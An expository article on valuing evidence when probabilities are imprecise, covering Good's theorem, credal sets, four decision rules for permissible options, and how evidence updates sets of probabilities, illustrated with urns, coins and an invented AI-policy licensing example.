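# The value of information when evidence narrows the set of permissible options

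## Valuing evidence with one probability function, and with many

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision maker can expect to do by seeing some evidence before choosing than by choosing immediately. Health economists use it to decide which further studies deserve funding, and philosophers use it to explain why a rational person should want evidence at all. The usual theory assumes that the decision maker can attach a single probability to every relevant event. Often the evidence is too thin or too conflicting for that, and it supports a range of probabilities instead. Different options are then best at different points in the range, and several can be permissible. New evidence may rule out one of them without settling which of the others is best, and the usual theory has no obvious way to assign a value to this narrowing.

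### One probability function

Let $p$ be a probability function, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world $s$, and let $u(a,s)$ be the payoff of option $a$ in state $s$. The expected value of $a$ is the average of its payoffs, weighted by probability:

$$E_p(a)=\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Payoffs are in units of utility, a scale on which each additional unit matters as much to the decision maker as the last. Someone who has to choose now takes the option with the highest expected value, $\max_a E_p(a)$.

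Suppose an observation is possible first. It has results $e_1,\dots,e_t$, exactly one of which will occur. After seeing $e_k$ the decision maker updates by Bayes' rule, which replaces $p(s)$ with $p(s\mid e_k)$, the probability of $s$ given $e_k$, and then picks the best option by the new probabilities. The classical value of information is the expected value of choosing after the evidence minus that of choosing now:

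$$V(p)=\sum_k p(e_k)\max_a E_p(a\mid e_k)\;-\;\max_a E_p(a)$$

Any cost of getting the evidence is then subtracted from this figure. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, describes the three versions that health economists use. All three use this formula but differ in what the observation reveals: every unknown in the model (perfect information), one group of unknowns (partial perfect information), or the data from a study of a given design (sample information).

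*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) includes a small example that illustrates the formula. Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y ten white ones. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble will come from. A bet on black pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white, and declining the bet pays 0. Before deciding, the bettor may find out which urn the toss selected.

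| | Urn X (probability 0.5) | Urn Y (probability 0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best in the column | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

Without learning which urn it is, the bettor should bet and can expect 1. A bettor who will learn the urn first will bet if it is X and decline if it is Y, and can expect 1.5, so the information is worth 0.5. The 1.5 is an average calculated before the bettor learns the urn, and the news can still be bad. If the bettor learns that the urn is Y, their expectation falls from 1 to 0.

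### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that $V(p)$ is never negative. His proof answered a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had posed ten years earlier. If a probability is always relative to some body of evidence, then a probability based on little evidence is as correct, relative to that evidence, as one based on a lot, so why prefer the second? Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the answer back through Leonard Savage's 1954 book to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

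The proof needs only a table like the one above, with a row for each option and a column for each possible result. Each cell holds the expected value of that option given that result. Averaging along a row, with each column weighted by its probability, gives back the option's expected value now. Someone who chooses now is therefore picking one row for its average, while someone who waits picks the best cell in whichever column turns up. For any option $a$,

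$$E_p(a)=\sum_k p(e_k)\,E_p(a\mid e_k)\;\le\;\sum_k p(e_k)\max_b E_p(b\mid e_k)$$

because no cell is larger than the largest cell in its column. The inequality holds for every row, so it holds for the best row. The average of the column maxima is at least the maximum of the averages, and that is the theorem.

The two sides are equal when a single option is at least tied for best in every column that has a positive probability, so evidence that cannot change the choice is worth nothing. If X instead has eight black marbles and Y has two, with white ones making up the ten in each urn, the bet is worth 2.2 on X and −0.2 on Y. Learning the urn still changes what the bettor does, but raises the expectation only from 1 to 1.1. With seven black marbles in X and three in Y, the bet is worth 1.8 on X and 0.2 on Y. The bettor should now bet whichever urn it is, so learning the urn has a value of exactly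 zero, even though it is highly relevant to the colour of the marble.

Good's proof is valid, so free evidence can do harm only when one of his assumptions fails. The simplest assumption is that getting the evidence doesn't change the payoffs. Bradley and Steele give the example of a friend who offers to reveal the end of a novel you are reading, which costs no money but spoils the book. Another assumption is that the act of looking is not itself evidence about the state of the world. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, imagines a predictor who fills two boxes with different sums depending on whether the chooser was likely to look out of the window first. On one standard theory of rational choice, the chooser should then prefer not to look.

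The theorem also assumes that the decision maker will update by Bayes' rule and knows this in advance, and that the possible results do not overlap. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, challenge the last assumption with the example of an unmarked clock. Its single hand can point in any of sixty directions, and a glance fixes the direction only to within one place on either side. Someone can buy a bet on "odd" or a bet on "even", each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins. Before the glance each bet is worth 50 cents, so it is sensible to buy neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so the bet on "even" now looks worth 67 cents, but it is certain to lose because 53 is odd. A glance favours the losing bet in the same way wherever the hand points, so looking leads to a certain loss of 60 cents. Epistemologists dispute whether a glance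 really provides overlapping evidence of this kind.

The most important assumption here is that the decision maker maximises expected value, which presupposes a single probability function. As Ahmed and Salow note, Good himself raised a worry about this assumption in 1974, and he credited the worry to the philosophers Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld.

### Many probability functions

A credal set, written $\mathcal{P}$, is the set of probability functions that a decision maker's evidence leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) offers the picture of a committee: each function is the opinion of one member, and the committee as a whole stands for the beliefs of one person. An option then has as many expected values as there are functions in the set. The smallest is its lower expectation and the largest its upper expectation:

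$$\underline{E}(a)=\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}E_p(a),\qquad \overline{E}(a)=\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}E_p(a)$$

(For sets without a least or greatest value, the mathematician writes inf and sup.)

Such sets arise in ordinary work. In Iskandar's leading example, two defensible reviews of the same clinical literature disagree. Analysts may also have several acceptable model structures and no grounds for choosing among them, or may know bounds on a quantity but not its distribution. Sometimes they know the probability of each of two events but not how the events are related. If each event has probability 0.6, the probability that both occur can be anything from 0.2 to 0.6.

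Scarce data is the most debated source of imprecise probabilities. A single probability function would normally put heads at 0.5 both for a coin that has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses and for a coin that nobody has ever tossed. Defenders of single probabilities correctly reply that the two cases differ in how far each 0.5 would move after a few more tosses. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this does not account for a preference for betting on the tested coin, which many people have and which does not look foolish. Levi went further and held that on some evidence a definite number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary", however clearly the person had thought the matter through. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes the passage.

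Averaging the candidates produces a single function, but that function can contradict a point on which all the candidates agree. Suppose two experts both regard X and Y as independent events. One gives each event a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. The average gives each event a probability of 1/2 and gives both together a probability of 5/18. Independence would require 1/4, so the averaged function treats X and Y as dependent, though neither expert does.

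### Where the classical formula breaks down

In *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, Troffaes (2007) considers a coin whose probability of heads is known only to lie between 0.28 and 0.70. Three of the gambles on offer are enough to show the difficulty.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Best when heads has probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
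| A | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | above 2/3 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | below 2/5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | between 2/5 and 2/3 |

Each gamble is best for some probability in the range, so a decision maker with this evidence is undecided among them, which is different from finding them equally good. Someone who finds A and B equally good will take A if it improves even slightly. Here, adding 0.1 to both of A's payoffs leaves the decision maker undecided, because B is still better by 1.66 if the probability of heads is 0.28.

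Suppose the decision maker can see how the coin lands before choosing. Taking A on heads and B on tails guarantees 4, whatever the probabilities. The first term of the classical formula is therefore the same for every probability function, and only the subtracted term, the value of the best option now, varies. If the probability of heads is 0.28, the best option now is B, worth 2.88, and the information is worth 1.12. At 0.4, the best option is still B, but it is worth only 2.40, and the information is worth 1.60. At 0.70, the best option is A, worth 2.80, and the information is worth 1.20. Iskandar calls the range of these values, here 1.12 to 1.60, the fixed-measure envelope. It is a useful check on robustness. If seeing the toss costs 1, paying is worthwhile under every function in the set, and if it costs 2, paying is worthwhile under none. At a cost of 1.40, the answer depends on which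 function is used, and the evidence does not support choosing one over the others.

Each figure in the envelope assumes a different choice in the absence of evidence, so the envelope still doesn't give the value of the information to someone who holds the whole set. Without evidence, both A and C are permissible. A person who would have chosen C gains between 1.30 and 1.72 from seeing the toss, while one who would have chosen A gains between 1.20 and 2.88. Most of the range for A lies above the top of the envelope.

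Most evidence is less complete than the sight of the coin on the table, and then the other half of the formula fails too. Suppose a laboratory examines the coin and reports that the probability of heads is between 0.45 and 0.70. This rules out gamble B, since C has a higher expected value at every point in the new range, but A and C both remain permissible. Someone who was going to take C anyway gains nothing. Someone who was going to take B and moves to C gains between 0.25 and 1.50. But someone who was going to take B may instead move to A, which is still the best gamble if the probability of heads is above 2/3. If the true probability is 0.45, that move loses 0.40. So a decision maker who responds permissibly to the report may end up with something worse, even though the report removed an option that nobody should now choose.

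Good's theorem holds for each function in the set taken singly, but this does not make the formula work for the whole set. Each function favours free evidence on the assumption that the later choice will maximise expected value by that same function. When the functions disagree after the evidence is in, that assumption has no support, and Bradley and Steele show that under some decision rules a person will even pay to avoid free evidence. The value of the evidence therefore depends on how the decision maker chooses when the functions disagree. Some rules score each option with a single number, such as its lower expectation, so one can again subtract the value of choosing now from the value of choosing later. Others, including E-admissibility and maximality, return only a set of permissible options. Iskandar observes that such rules need a further convention before they yield a single value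 for information, but does not develop one. The owner of Troffaes's coin needs such a value in practice, because the laboratory will charge for its report, and the report may do no more than rule out B. To judge the fee, the owner has to know what ruling out an option is worth.

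## Which options each rule leaves standing

To work out the value of removing an option, one must first know which options were permissible. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for deciding this. If the credal set contains a single probability function, the four rules below all agree with the usual theory and permit only options that maximise expected value. With a larger credal set, they can permit four different sets of options in the same problem.

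### A policy example

The following example and its figures are invented. A government must decide what to do about a new type of AI system that may be dangerous. It can let the developers proceed, license the system for restricted use, or pause its release. The evidence supports any probability of danger, $p$, from 0.1 to 0.4.

| | No danger | Danger | Expected value | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Best when $p$ is |
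|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | −90 | $10-100p$ | −30 | 0 | below 0.05 |
| License | 6 | −14 | $6-20p$ | −2 | 4 | between 0.05 and 0.3 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | above 0.3 |

Licensing gives up some of the benefit of proceeding in return for a much smaller loss if the danger is real. The best option changes at $p=0.05$, which is outside the range the evidence supports, and again at $p=0.3$, which is inside it.

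### The four rules

Each probability function in this credal set comes down to one value of $p$, so the general definitions are easy to apply.

| Rule | Option $a$ is permissible if | Permissible in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | $\overline{E}(a)\ge\underline{E}(b)$ for every rival $b$ | proceed, license, pause |
| Maximality | for every rival $b$, some $p\in\mathcal{P}$ has $E_p(a)\ge E_p(b)$ | license, pause |
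| E-admissibility | some $p\in\mathcal{P}$ has $E_p(a)\ge E_p(b)$ for every rival $b$ | license, pause |
| Γ-maximin | $\underline{E}(a)\ge\underline{E}(b)$ for every rival $b$ | pause |

Interval dominance uses only the two ends of each option's range of expected values. It rejects an option if its upper expectation is below some rival's lower expectation. Proceeding has an upper expectation of 0, which equals the lower expectation of pausing, so the rule does not reject it. If the evidence supported nothing below 0.11, the upper expectation of proceeding would be −1 and the rule would reject it. Bradley (2015), in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, traces the idea to the philosopher Henry Kyburg, who discussed it in 1983 as "Principle III" and changed his mind after comments from Teddy Seidenfeld. The version Bradley attributes to Kyburg is stricter, since it chooses an option only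 if its lower expectation is at least as high as every rival's upper expectation. Often no option passes that test, so the form used today only rules options out.

Maximality rejects an option if a single rival has a higher expected value under every function in the credal set. Licensing beats proceeding by $80p-4$, which is 4 at the low end of $p$'s range and 28 at the high end, so maximality rejects proceeding. Interval dominance does not, because the range for licensing, −2 to 4, overlaps the range for proceeding, −30 to 0. But the best case for proceeding and the worst case for licensing occur at different values of $p$, so they cannot both hold. The statistician Peter Walley named maximality. A forum post, *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, tentatively credits the idea to the economist Amartya Sen in 1970, and Bradley's analysis of the rule draws on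 Sen's work on social choice.

E-admissibility requires an option to be at least tied for best under some function in the credal set. Licensing passes for $p$ from 0.1 to 0.3 and pausing for $p$ from 0.3 to 0.4. Isaac Levi proposed the rule in 1974, and the E stands for "expectation". Troffaes also cites a 1952 paper by I. J. Good, who proved the theorem on free evidence. If the functions are pictured as members of a committee, maximality rejects an option when all the members prefer the same alternative, while E-admissibility rejects it when each member prefers some alternative, even if their alternatives differ.

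Γ-maximin ranks options by their lower expectations, here −30, −2 and 0, and selects the option with the highest. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule an axiomatic basis in 1989. Troffaes compares it to a game against nature in which nature chooses the probability function that is worst for the player.

### How the permissible sets nest

The definitions of maximality and E-admissibility differ mainly in the order of their clauses. An option $a$ is E-admissible if one function makes it at least as good as all its rivals. Maximality allows a different function for each rival but doesn't require it, so every E-admissible option is maximal.

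Every maximal option in turn survives interval dominance. To see why, suppose that interval dominance rejects $a$ because of a rival $b$. Then

$$E_p(b)\;\ge\;\underline{E}(b)\;>\;\overline{E}(a)\;\ge\;E_p(a)\quad\text{for every }p\in\mathcal{P},$$

so $b$ beats $a$ under every function, and $a$ is not maximal.

A Γ-maximin choice is always maximal too. Suppose that $b$ beats $a$ under every function, and let $q$ be the function that gives $b$ its lowest expected value. Then

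$$\underline{E}(b)=E_q(b)\;>\;E_q(a)\;\ge\;\underline{E}(a),$$

so $a$ did not have the highest lower expectation, and Γ-maximin would not have picked it.

However, a Γ-maximin choice need not be E-admissible. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) contains Seidenfeld's standard example. An event E has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. Option A pays 1 if E happens, option B pays 1 if it doesn't, and option C pays 0.4 for certain. The lower expectations of A and B are both 0.25, so Γ-maximin picks C. But whatever the probability of E, either A or B is worth at least 0.5, so C is never the best option and is the only one that E-admissibility rejects. Maximality permits all three, because no option is better than another at every probability of E. A is worth less than C when that probability is below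 0.4, and B is worth less than C when it is above 0.6.

The same example shows why the credal set has to include its endpoints. Suppose the probability of E can be any value above 0.4 and up to 0.75. Then A has a higher expected value than C under every function in the set. But the expected value of A can be arbitrarily close to 0.4, so its lower bound equals that of C, and Γ-maximin ranks the two equally.

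Troffaes's coin has a probability of heads between 0.28 and 0.70. When the other three gambles from his paper are added to the menu, each of the four rules leaves a different set of options. Gambles 1 to 3 are those labelled A, B and C in the previous section.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Rules that permit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | all but Γ-maximin |
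| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | all but Γ-maximin |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | all but Γ-maximin |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | none |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | all but E-admissibility |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | interval dominance only |

Gamble 4 fails even interval dominance, because gamble 5 guarantees more than gamble 4's highest expected value. Gamble 6 pays slightly more than gamble 1 on heads, but gamble 1 has the higher expected value whenever the probability of heads is below 0.75. As with Seidenfeld's C, no single rival beats gamble 5 throughout the range, but at each point some rival does.

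### Computing the sets

For $n$ options, interval dominance takes $2n$ calculations, a lower and an upper expectation for each option. Maximality takes $n^2-n$, one for each ordered pair. With 100 options, that is 200 calculations for interval dominance and 9,900 for maximality. Each maximality calculation compares an option $a$ with a rival $b$ by finding the smallest value of $E_p(b)-E_p(a)$ across the credal set, and $a$ is ruled out if that value is positive. When linear inequalities define the credal set, each calculation under either rule is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. The policy example hardly needs software, because the difference between any two options' expected values is a straight line in $p$, so comparing the options at $p=0.1$ and $p=0.4$ is enough.

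A test for E-admissibility has to cover the whole range of probabilities, not just the endpoints. Gamble 3 is best only in the middle of the coin's range, so someone who checked only 0.28 and 0.70 would wrongly reject it. Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*, solve the problem with one linear program per option. Each program searches the credal set for a probability function under which the option is at least as good as each of the others. In the policy example, proceeding is at least as good as licensing only if $p\le 0.05$, but the evidence requires $p\ge 0.1$, so proceeding is not E-admissible. Pausing is E-admissible because it is at least as good as proceeding when $p\ge 0.1$ and at least as good as licensing when $p\ge 0.3$, and every value from 0.3 to 0.4 meets both conditions.

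Sometimes a decision maker can't state bounds on the probabilities but can say which options they would definitely reject from certain menus. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, derive the credal set from such statements. Rejecting an option from a menu of three means only that at least one of the other two is better, so the resulting set can have gaps. Their algorithm treats each possibility as a separate linear problem, and an option is E-admissible if any of these problems has a solution.

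Interval dominance takes the least computation of the set-valued rules, and maximality and E-admissibility reject every option it rejects. Troffaes therefore suggests applying it before one of the more demanding tests. Some recent work uses it as the final rule. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), a language model has a lower and an upper probability for each candidate answer. It commits to an answer if only one survives interval dominance, and otherwise presents all the survivors. The rule is attractive there partly because it needs only the bounds on each candidate, not the whole credal set.

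### When maximality and E-admissibility agree

With only two options, maximality and E-admissibility always agree, because each option has only one rival. With more options, whether they agree can depend on whether mixtures are available. Suppose the person choosing among A, B and C may also toss a fair coin and take A on heads and B on tails. This mixture is worth 0.5 whether or not E happens, so it beats C under every probability function, and maximality now excludes C, as E-admissibility already did. The mixture is also the new Γ-maximin choice, and it is E-admissible because it ties with A and B when the probability of E is 0.5.

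Schervish and colleagues prove this in general. If the credal set is convex (it includes every weighted average of its members) and contains its own boundary, then every option that is not E-admissible loses to some mixture of E-admissible options. So once all mixtures are available, the two rules permit the same options, a result that Walley had already proved. The boundary condition is needed because, in one of their counterexamples, whether an option is E-admissible depends on whether the credal set includes a single boundary point, while maximality permits the option either way, even when all mixtures are available.

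Mixtures are not always available in practice. Iskandar notes that strategies in health-economic models are discrete and often impossible to randomise, so he leaves out lotteries unless someone lists them as options. Without mixtures, the two rules differ on at least one finite menu whenever the credal set contains more than one function, as De Bock (2020) proves in *Archimedean Choice Functions*.

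De Bock also identifies the axioms that separate them. Both rules satisfy a set of conditions that he calls Archimedean. The central one is that if an option is strictly better than another, there is some positive price, perhaps a tiny one, that the person would pay to swap. Another is that adding the same gamble to every option makes no difference to the choice. The rules part over two further axioms:

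- *Binary*: an option is permissible on a menu exactly when it is permissible against each rival taken alone.
- *Mixing*: if adding mixtures of the rivals to a menu would rule an option out, then the rivals by themselves already rule it out.

The Archimedean conditions plus the binary axiom give maximality, and the Archimedean conditions plus mixing give E-admissibility. The two axioms disagree about option C in Seidenfeld's example. The binary axiom permits C because C is permissible when the only alternative is A and when the only alternative is B. Mixing rules C out because a coin toss between A and B is better. Anyone who accepts both axioms has to maximise expected value with a single probability function.

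### The case for and against each rule

E-admissibility, maximality and Γ-maximin all pass one traditional test of rationality, so the test doesn't help to choose among them. Schervish and colleagues show that a person who follows any of these rules will never accept a finite collection of bets that is certain to lose money overall, provided that they strictly prefer each bet to not betting.

Troffaes leans towards E-admissibility over maximality because of cases where a mixture of gambles beats a permitted option. Taking gamble 2 with probability 20% and gamble 3 with probability 80% is worth 2.40 however the coin lands, so it seems odd to permit gamble 5, as maximality does, when it pays only 2.35. Bradley disagrees, and asks why a lottery that is not on the menu should disqualify an option that is. He also objects that E-admissibility can forbid a diner to order steak from the full menu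 even though it permits steak against fish alone and against chicken alone. The appeal to mixtures is strongest where the decision maker could randomise privately, since anyone can toss a coin to choose between A and B. It is weaker for a government, which could hardly settle a safety policy by lot. The dispute doesn't affect the policy example, because both rules permit licensing and pausing.

Bradley treats maximality as a minimum standard, so an option that meets it may still be a bad choice. He considers a coin about which nothing is known. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays a tiny sum for certain, plus £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. If the tiny sum is a penny and the coin is fair, the first bet is worth 50p and the second about 1.1p. But if the coin can never land heads, the second is better by a penny, so maximality permits it. The other three rules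 also permit it, and Γ-maximin requires it.

Interval dominance is even more permissive than maximality. It also permits options like gamble 6, which a single rival beats under every function. Permitting them is hard to defend except on the grounds that the rule takes less computation.

Γ-maximin has the practical advantage that it almost always returns a single option. Iskandar recommends it for a payer or regulator who needs a conclusion that holds under every probability function still compatible with the evidence, though he warns that it can be very conservative when the credal set is wide. Its main theoretical defect is that it can reverse a choice because of a prize that has nothing to do with that choice. Bradley's example uses a fair die and a coin of unknown bias. If the die lands even, the player receives 6 if the coin lands tails. If it lands odd, the player receives whichever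 of two bets they picked in advance:

| | Heads | Tails | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet alone | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Second bet alone | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| First bet, averaged over the die | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Second bet, averaged over the die | 1 | 7 | 1 |

The choice matters only if the die lands odd, and in that case Γ-maximin selects the second bet. Before the roll, the rule selects the first, because the prize on tails offsets that bet's worst case. E-admissibility does not produce such reversals.

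Γ-maximin also responds differently to a smaller credal set. As Troffaes notes, under the other three rules, removing functions from the set can only shrink the list of permissible options. Γ-maximin can select an option that it previously ruled out. If the range in the policy example shrank to 0.1–0.25, maximality and E-admissibility would rule out pausing and still permit licensing. Γ-maximin would switch from pausing to licensing, whose lower expectation would have risen from −2 to 1.

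### Permissible but not equally good

Licensing and pausing, like the gambles on Troffaes's coin, are both permissible without being equally good, so a small improvement to one need not settle the choice. If a grant raised the value of licensing by 1 whatever happened, pausing would still be better than licensing by 1 at $p=0.4$, and both would remain permissible. Licensing would need a bonus of more than 2 to be better throughout the range, and pausing would need more than 4.

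This resistance to small bonuses answers a behaviourist objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. The objection is that people must eventually pick an option, and an observer can assume they consider it at least as good as the alternative, so talk of indecision adds nothing. The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguishes indifference from indecision by how each arises. An indifferent person has judged the two options equally preferable, which an undecided person has not done.

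De Bock and Decadt and colleagues accordingly treat an option as permissible when the decision maker has no grounds to reject it. Bradley compares this to a vegetarian who crosses out every dish on a menu that contains meat. The remaining dishes all pass that test, but they are not all equally appetising. If licensing and pausing were equally good under every probability function, evidence that ruled out one of them would be worth nothing, since the person could have taken either without loss. But each is worse than the other under some probability function in the range, so a person who picks one now may be picking the wrong one, and evidence could prevent that.

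Indecision of this kind can also lead a person to miss a certain gain. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined someone who is offered two bets in turn on a coin they know nothing about. The first bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. The expected value of each could be anything from −10 to 15, so refusing either one looks permissible. But a person who refuses both gives up a certain gain of 5. Elga concluded in 2010 that no acceptable rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid this, and that rational people should therefore have precise ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics then pointed out a rule that does forbid it, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Bradley and Steele argue instead that refusing both can be legitimate. The difficulty arises only when the person decides on the bets one at a time.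 If the two bets were offered together, as one choice among four options, all four rules would forbid refusing both, because accepting both is better by 5 under every probability function.

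## How evidence shifts, narrows or widens a set of probabilities

Evidence changes what a decision rule permits by changing the credal set. The standard way of updating the set is pointwise conditioning, which updates every probability function in it by Bayes' rule and keeps them all. After evidence $E$, the possible probabilities of a hypothesis $H$ are

$$\mathcal{P}(H\mid E)=\{\,p(H\mid E):\ p\in\mathcal{P},\ p(E)>0\,\}$$

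Statisticians call this the generalized Bayes rule, and *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) describes it as the most widely used rule for updating lower and upper probabilities. The condition $p(E)>0$ is needed because Bayes' rule divides by $p(E)$, so it is undefined for a function that gave the evidence zero probability. One solution is to drop such functions. Another, which Vallinder mentions in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, is to admit only functions that give positive probability to everything that could happen.

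When evidence arrives, each probability function in the set changes as the usual theory requires, but the range the functions span can move, narrow or stay the same. In some cases, the range widens whatever the evidence turns out to be.

### A test of known accuracy

Suppose the government in the policy example can run a test on the AI system before deciding. The test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the system is dangerous. Its effect is easiest to follow in odds, which are the probability of danger divided by the probability of no danger. For a positive result, Bayes' rule becomes

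$$\frac{p(\text{danger}\mid +)}{p(\text{no danger}\mid +)}=\frac{p(\text{danger})}{p(\text{no danger})}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2}$$

A positive result multiplies the odds of danger by 4, and a negative result divides them by 4. The factor is the same for every function in the credal set because they all assign the test the same accuracy.

| | Lowest odds | Highest odds | Range of $p$ | E-admissible policies |
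|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 1/9 | 2/3 | 0.1 to 0.4 | license, pause |
| After a positive result | 4/9 | 8/3 | 0.308 to 0.727 | pause |
| After a negative result | 1/36 | 1/6 | 0.027 to 0.143 | proceed, license |

In every row the highest odds are six times the lowest. A more accurate test would move the range further, but the ratio would still be six, because multiplying two numbers by the same factor doesn't change their ratio.

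After a positive result, licensing is worth at most −0.15, less than the 0 from pausing, and all four decision rules permit only pausing. After a negative result, licensing is worth at least 3.14, so all four rules reject pausing. Γ-maximin permits only licensing, while the other three rules also permit proceeding, which is now worth between −4.29 and 7.30.

Both E-admissibility and maximality rejected proceeding before the test, but they permit it afterward. Under these rules, removing functions from a credal set cannot make a rejected option permissible. The test can, because it keeps every function and moves each to a new value of $p$. Those that started below about 0.174 end up below 0.05, where proceeding is the best policy.

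If repeated tests err independently, three positive results multiply the odds by 64 and put $p$ between 0.877 and 0.977. The highest odds are still six times the lowest, but near certainty this makes little difference to the probabilities. One positive and one negative result cancel out and return the range to 0.1–0.4. Bayesians often appeal to the fact that enough shared evidence brings different starting opinions together. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, cite the reply by Seidenfeld and his coauthors that the short run is often of greater interest than the limit. This reply applies to a government that has to decide after one or two tests.

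If a second test always made the same mistakes as the first, a second positive result would add nothing. Such cases are one reason to think that we learn more from varied sources than from closely related ones, a claim that philosophers call the Variety of Evidence Thesis. The thesis fails in some models with a single probability function, where repeating a study can be better than varying it. *On the value of varied evidence for imprecise probabilities* (Landes and Destercke, 2025) finds that with credal sets the thesis splits into two claims: that varied evidence does more to confirm a hypothesis, and that it does more to reduce uncertainty. Both claims can fail, for different parameter values and for different reasons. If the width of the range measures uncertainty, the government's test shows how evidence can confirm a hypothesis and still increase uncertainty. A positive result makes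 danger more probable under every function, yet it widens the range from 0.30 to 0.42.

### Data that narrow the range

Each test result has the same meaning under every function in the policy example. Only the functions' starting points differ, so testing preserves the ratio between them. Data can bring the functions together much faster if the data concern a frequency and each function's starting point has only limited weight.

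Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, published in 1996, has this feature. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, explains it with Walley's example of a closed bag of coloured marbles. Six draws produce blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and the question is how probable red is on a future draw. Each function in the model is equivalent to a record of $s$ imaginary earlier draws, of which a share $t$ were red. After $n$ reds in $N$ real draws, that function gives red a probability of

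$$\frac{n+st}{N+s}$$

All the functions have the same $s$, but $t$ can be anything between 0 and 1. The probability of red therefore ranges from $n/(N+s)$, if none of the imaginary draws were red, to $(n+s)/(N+s)$, if all of them were. The width of this range, $s/(N+s)$, depends on the number of marbles drawn but not on their colours.

With $s=2$, the probability of red ranges from 0 to 1 before any draws, from 0.125 to 0.375 after one red in six draws, and from 0.166 to 0.169 after 100 reds in 600. The model can thus distinguish an untested coin from a well-tested one, which a single probability for heads cannot do. Its range for heads is 0 to 1 before any tosses and 0.495 to 0.505 after 100 heads in 200 tosses.

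Walley's range also doesn't depend on how one classifies the colours. A traditional single-function method adds one imaginary draw of each class, so after the six draws it gives red a probability of 0.25 if the classes are "red" and "not red", but 0.2 if they are red, blue, green and "other".

However, the data do not determine $s$. As $s$ approaches zero, a single red draw makes it practically certain that the next marble will be red, and Bernard comments that one then learns too quickly. As $s$ grows without limit, no amount of data narrows the range.

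The model is also fragile. *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani, 2005) adds a small chance of misreading each observation. Suppose there are two types of marble, $s=2$, and the first two marbles both look red. If misreading is impossible, the probability of red is between 0.5 and 1. If there is any chance of misreading, however small, the range is 0 to 1 no matter how many marbles one draws, because someone who starts out almost certain that every marble is blue can explain each apparent red as a misreading.

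Very extreme starting points cause this result. In one example from Piatti and colleagues, each of 35 observations is right 80% of the time, and 12 of them indicate the first type. On a graph covering all values of $t$, the upper probability of the first type appears to be about 0.34. Its climb to 1 becomes visible only when they magnify the part above $t=0.99999$. Excluding such extreme values would make the model useful again, but someone would have to choose the cutoff, and the observations don't determine it.

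### Evidence that leaves the range unchanged

A range that contains every value strictly between 0 and 1 doesn't change after a test like the government's. The odds of danger can be any positive number, and multiplying all the positive numbers by 4 gives the same set. For example, the function that had danger at 0.5 moves to 0.8, and the one that had it at 0.2 takes its place at 0.5. A government that started with this range would find all three policies E-admissible before testing and after any number of tests.

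Evidence sometimes fails to narrow the range of probabilities, which philosophers call belief inertia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces discussion of it back at least to Levi's 1980 book. Vallinder describes a coin whose bias is completely unknown. If the credal set includes every way of spreading probability over the possible biases, then the probability of heads on the next flip can be anything between 0 and 1. After 500 heads and 500 tails it can still be anything between 0 and 1, although the coin now looks very close to fair. The philosopher James Joyce accepts this result because he thinks someone who knows nothing about the coin also has no definite views about how the flips should change their opinion.

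Joyce also describes a repair for people who find this hard to accept. It starts with a narrower range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, and requires each function to give some probability to every interval of possible biases. Vallinder proves that the repair fails, because the updated range always includes the entire starting range. Suppose 900 of 1,000 flips land heads. One function that meets both conditions is equivalent to a record of 7,200 earlier flips, 3,200 of them heads, so it starts at 0.44 and moves only to 0.50. Other functions in the set move much further, but enough of them move so little that the updated range still covers the original one.

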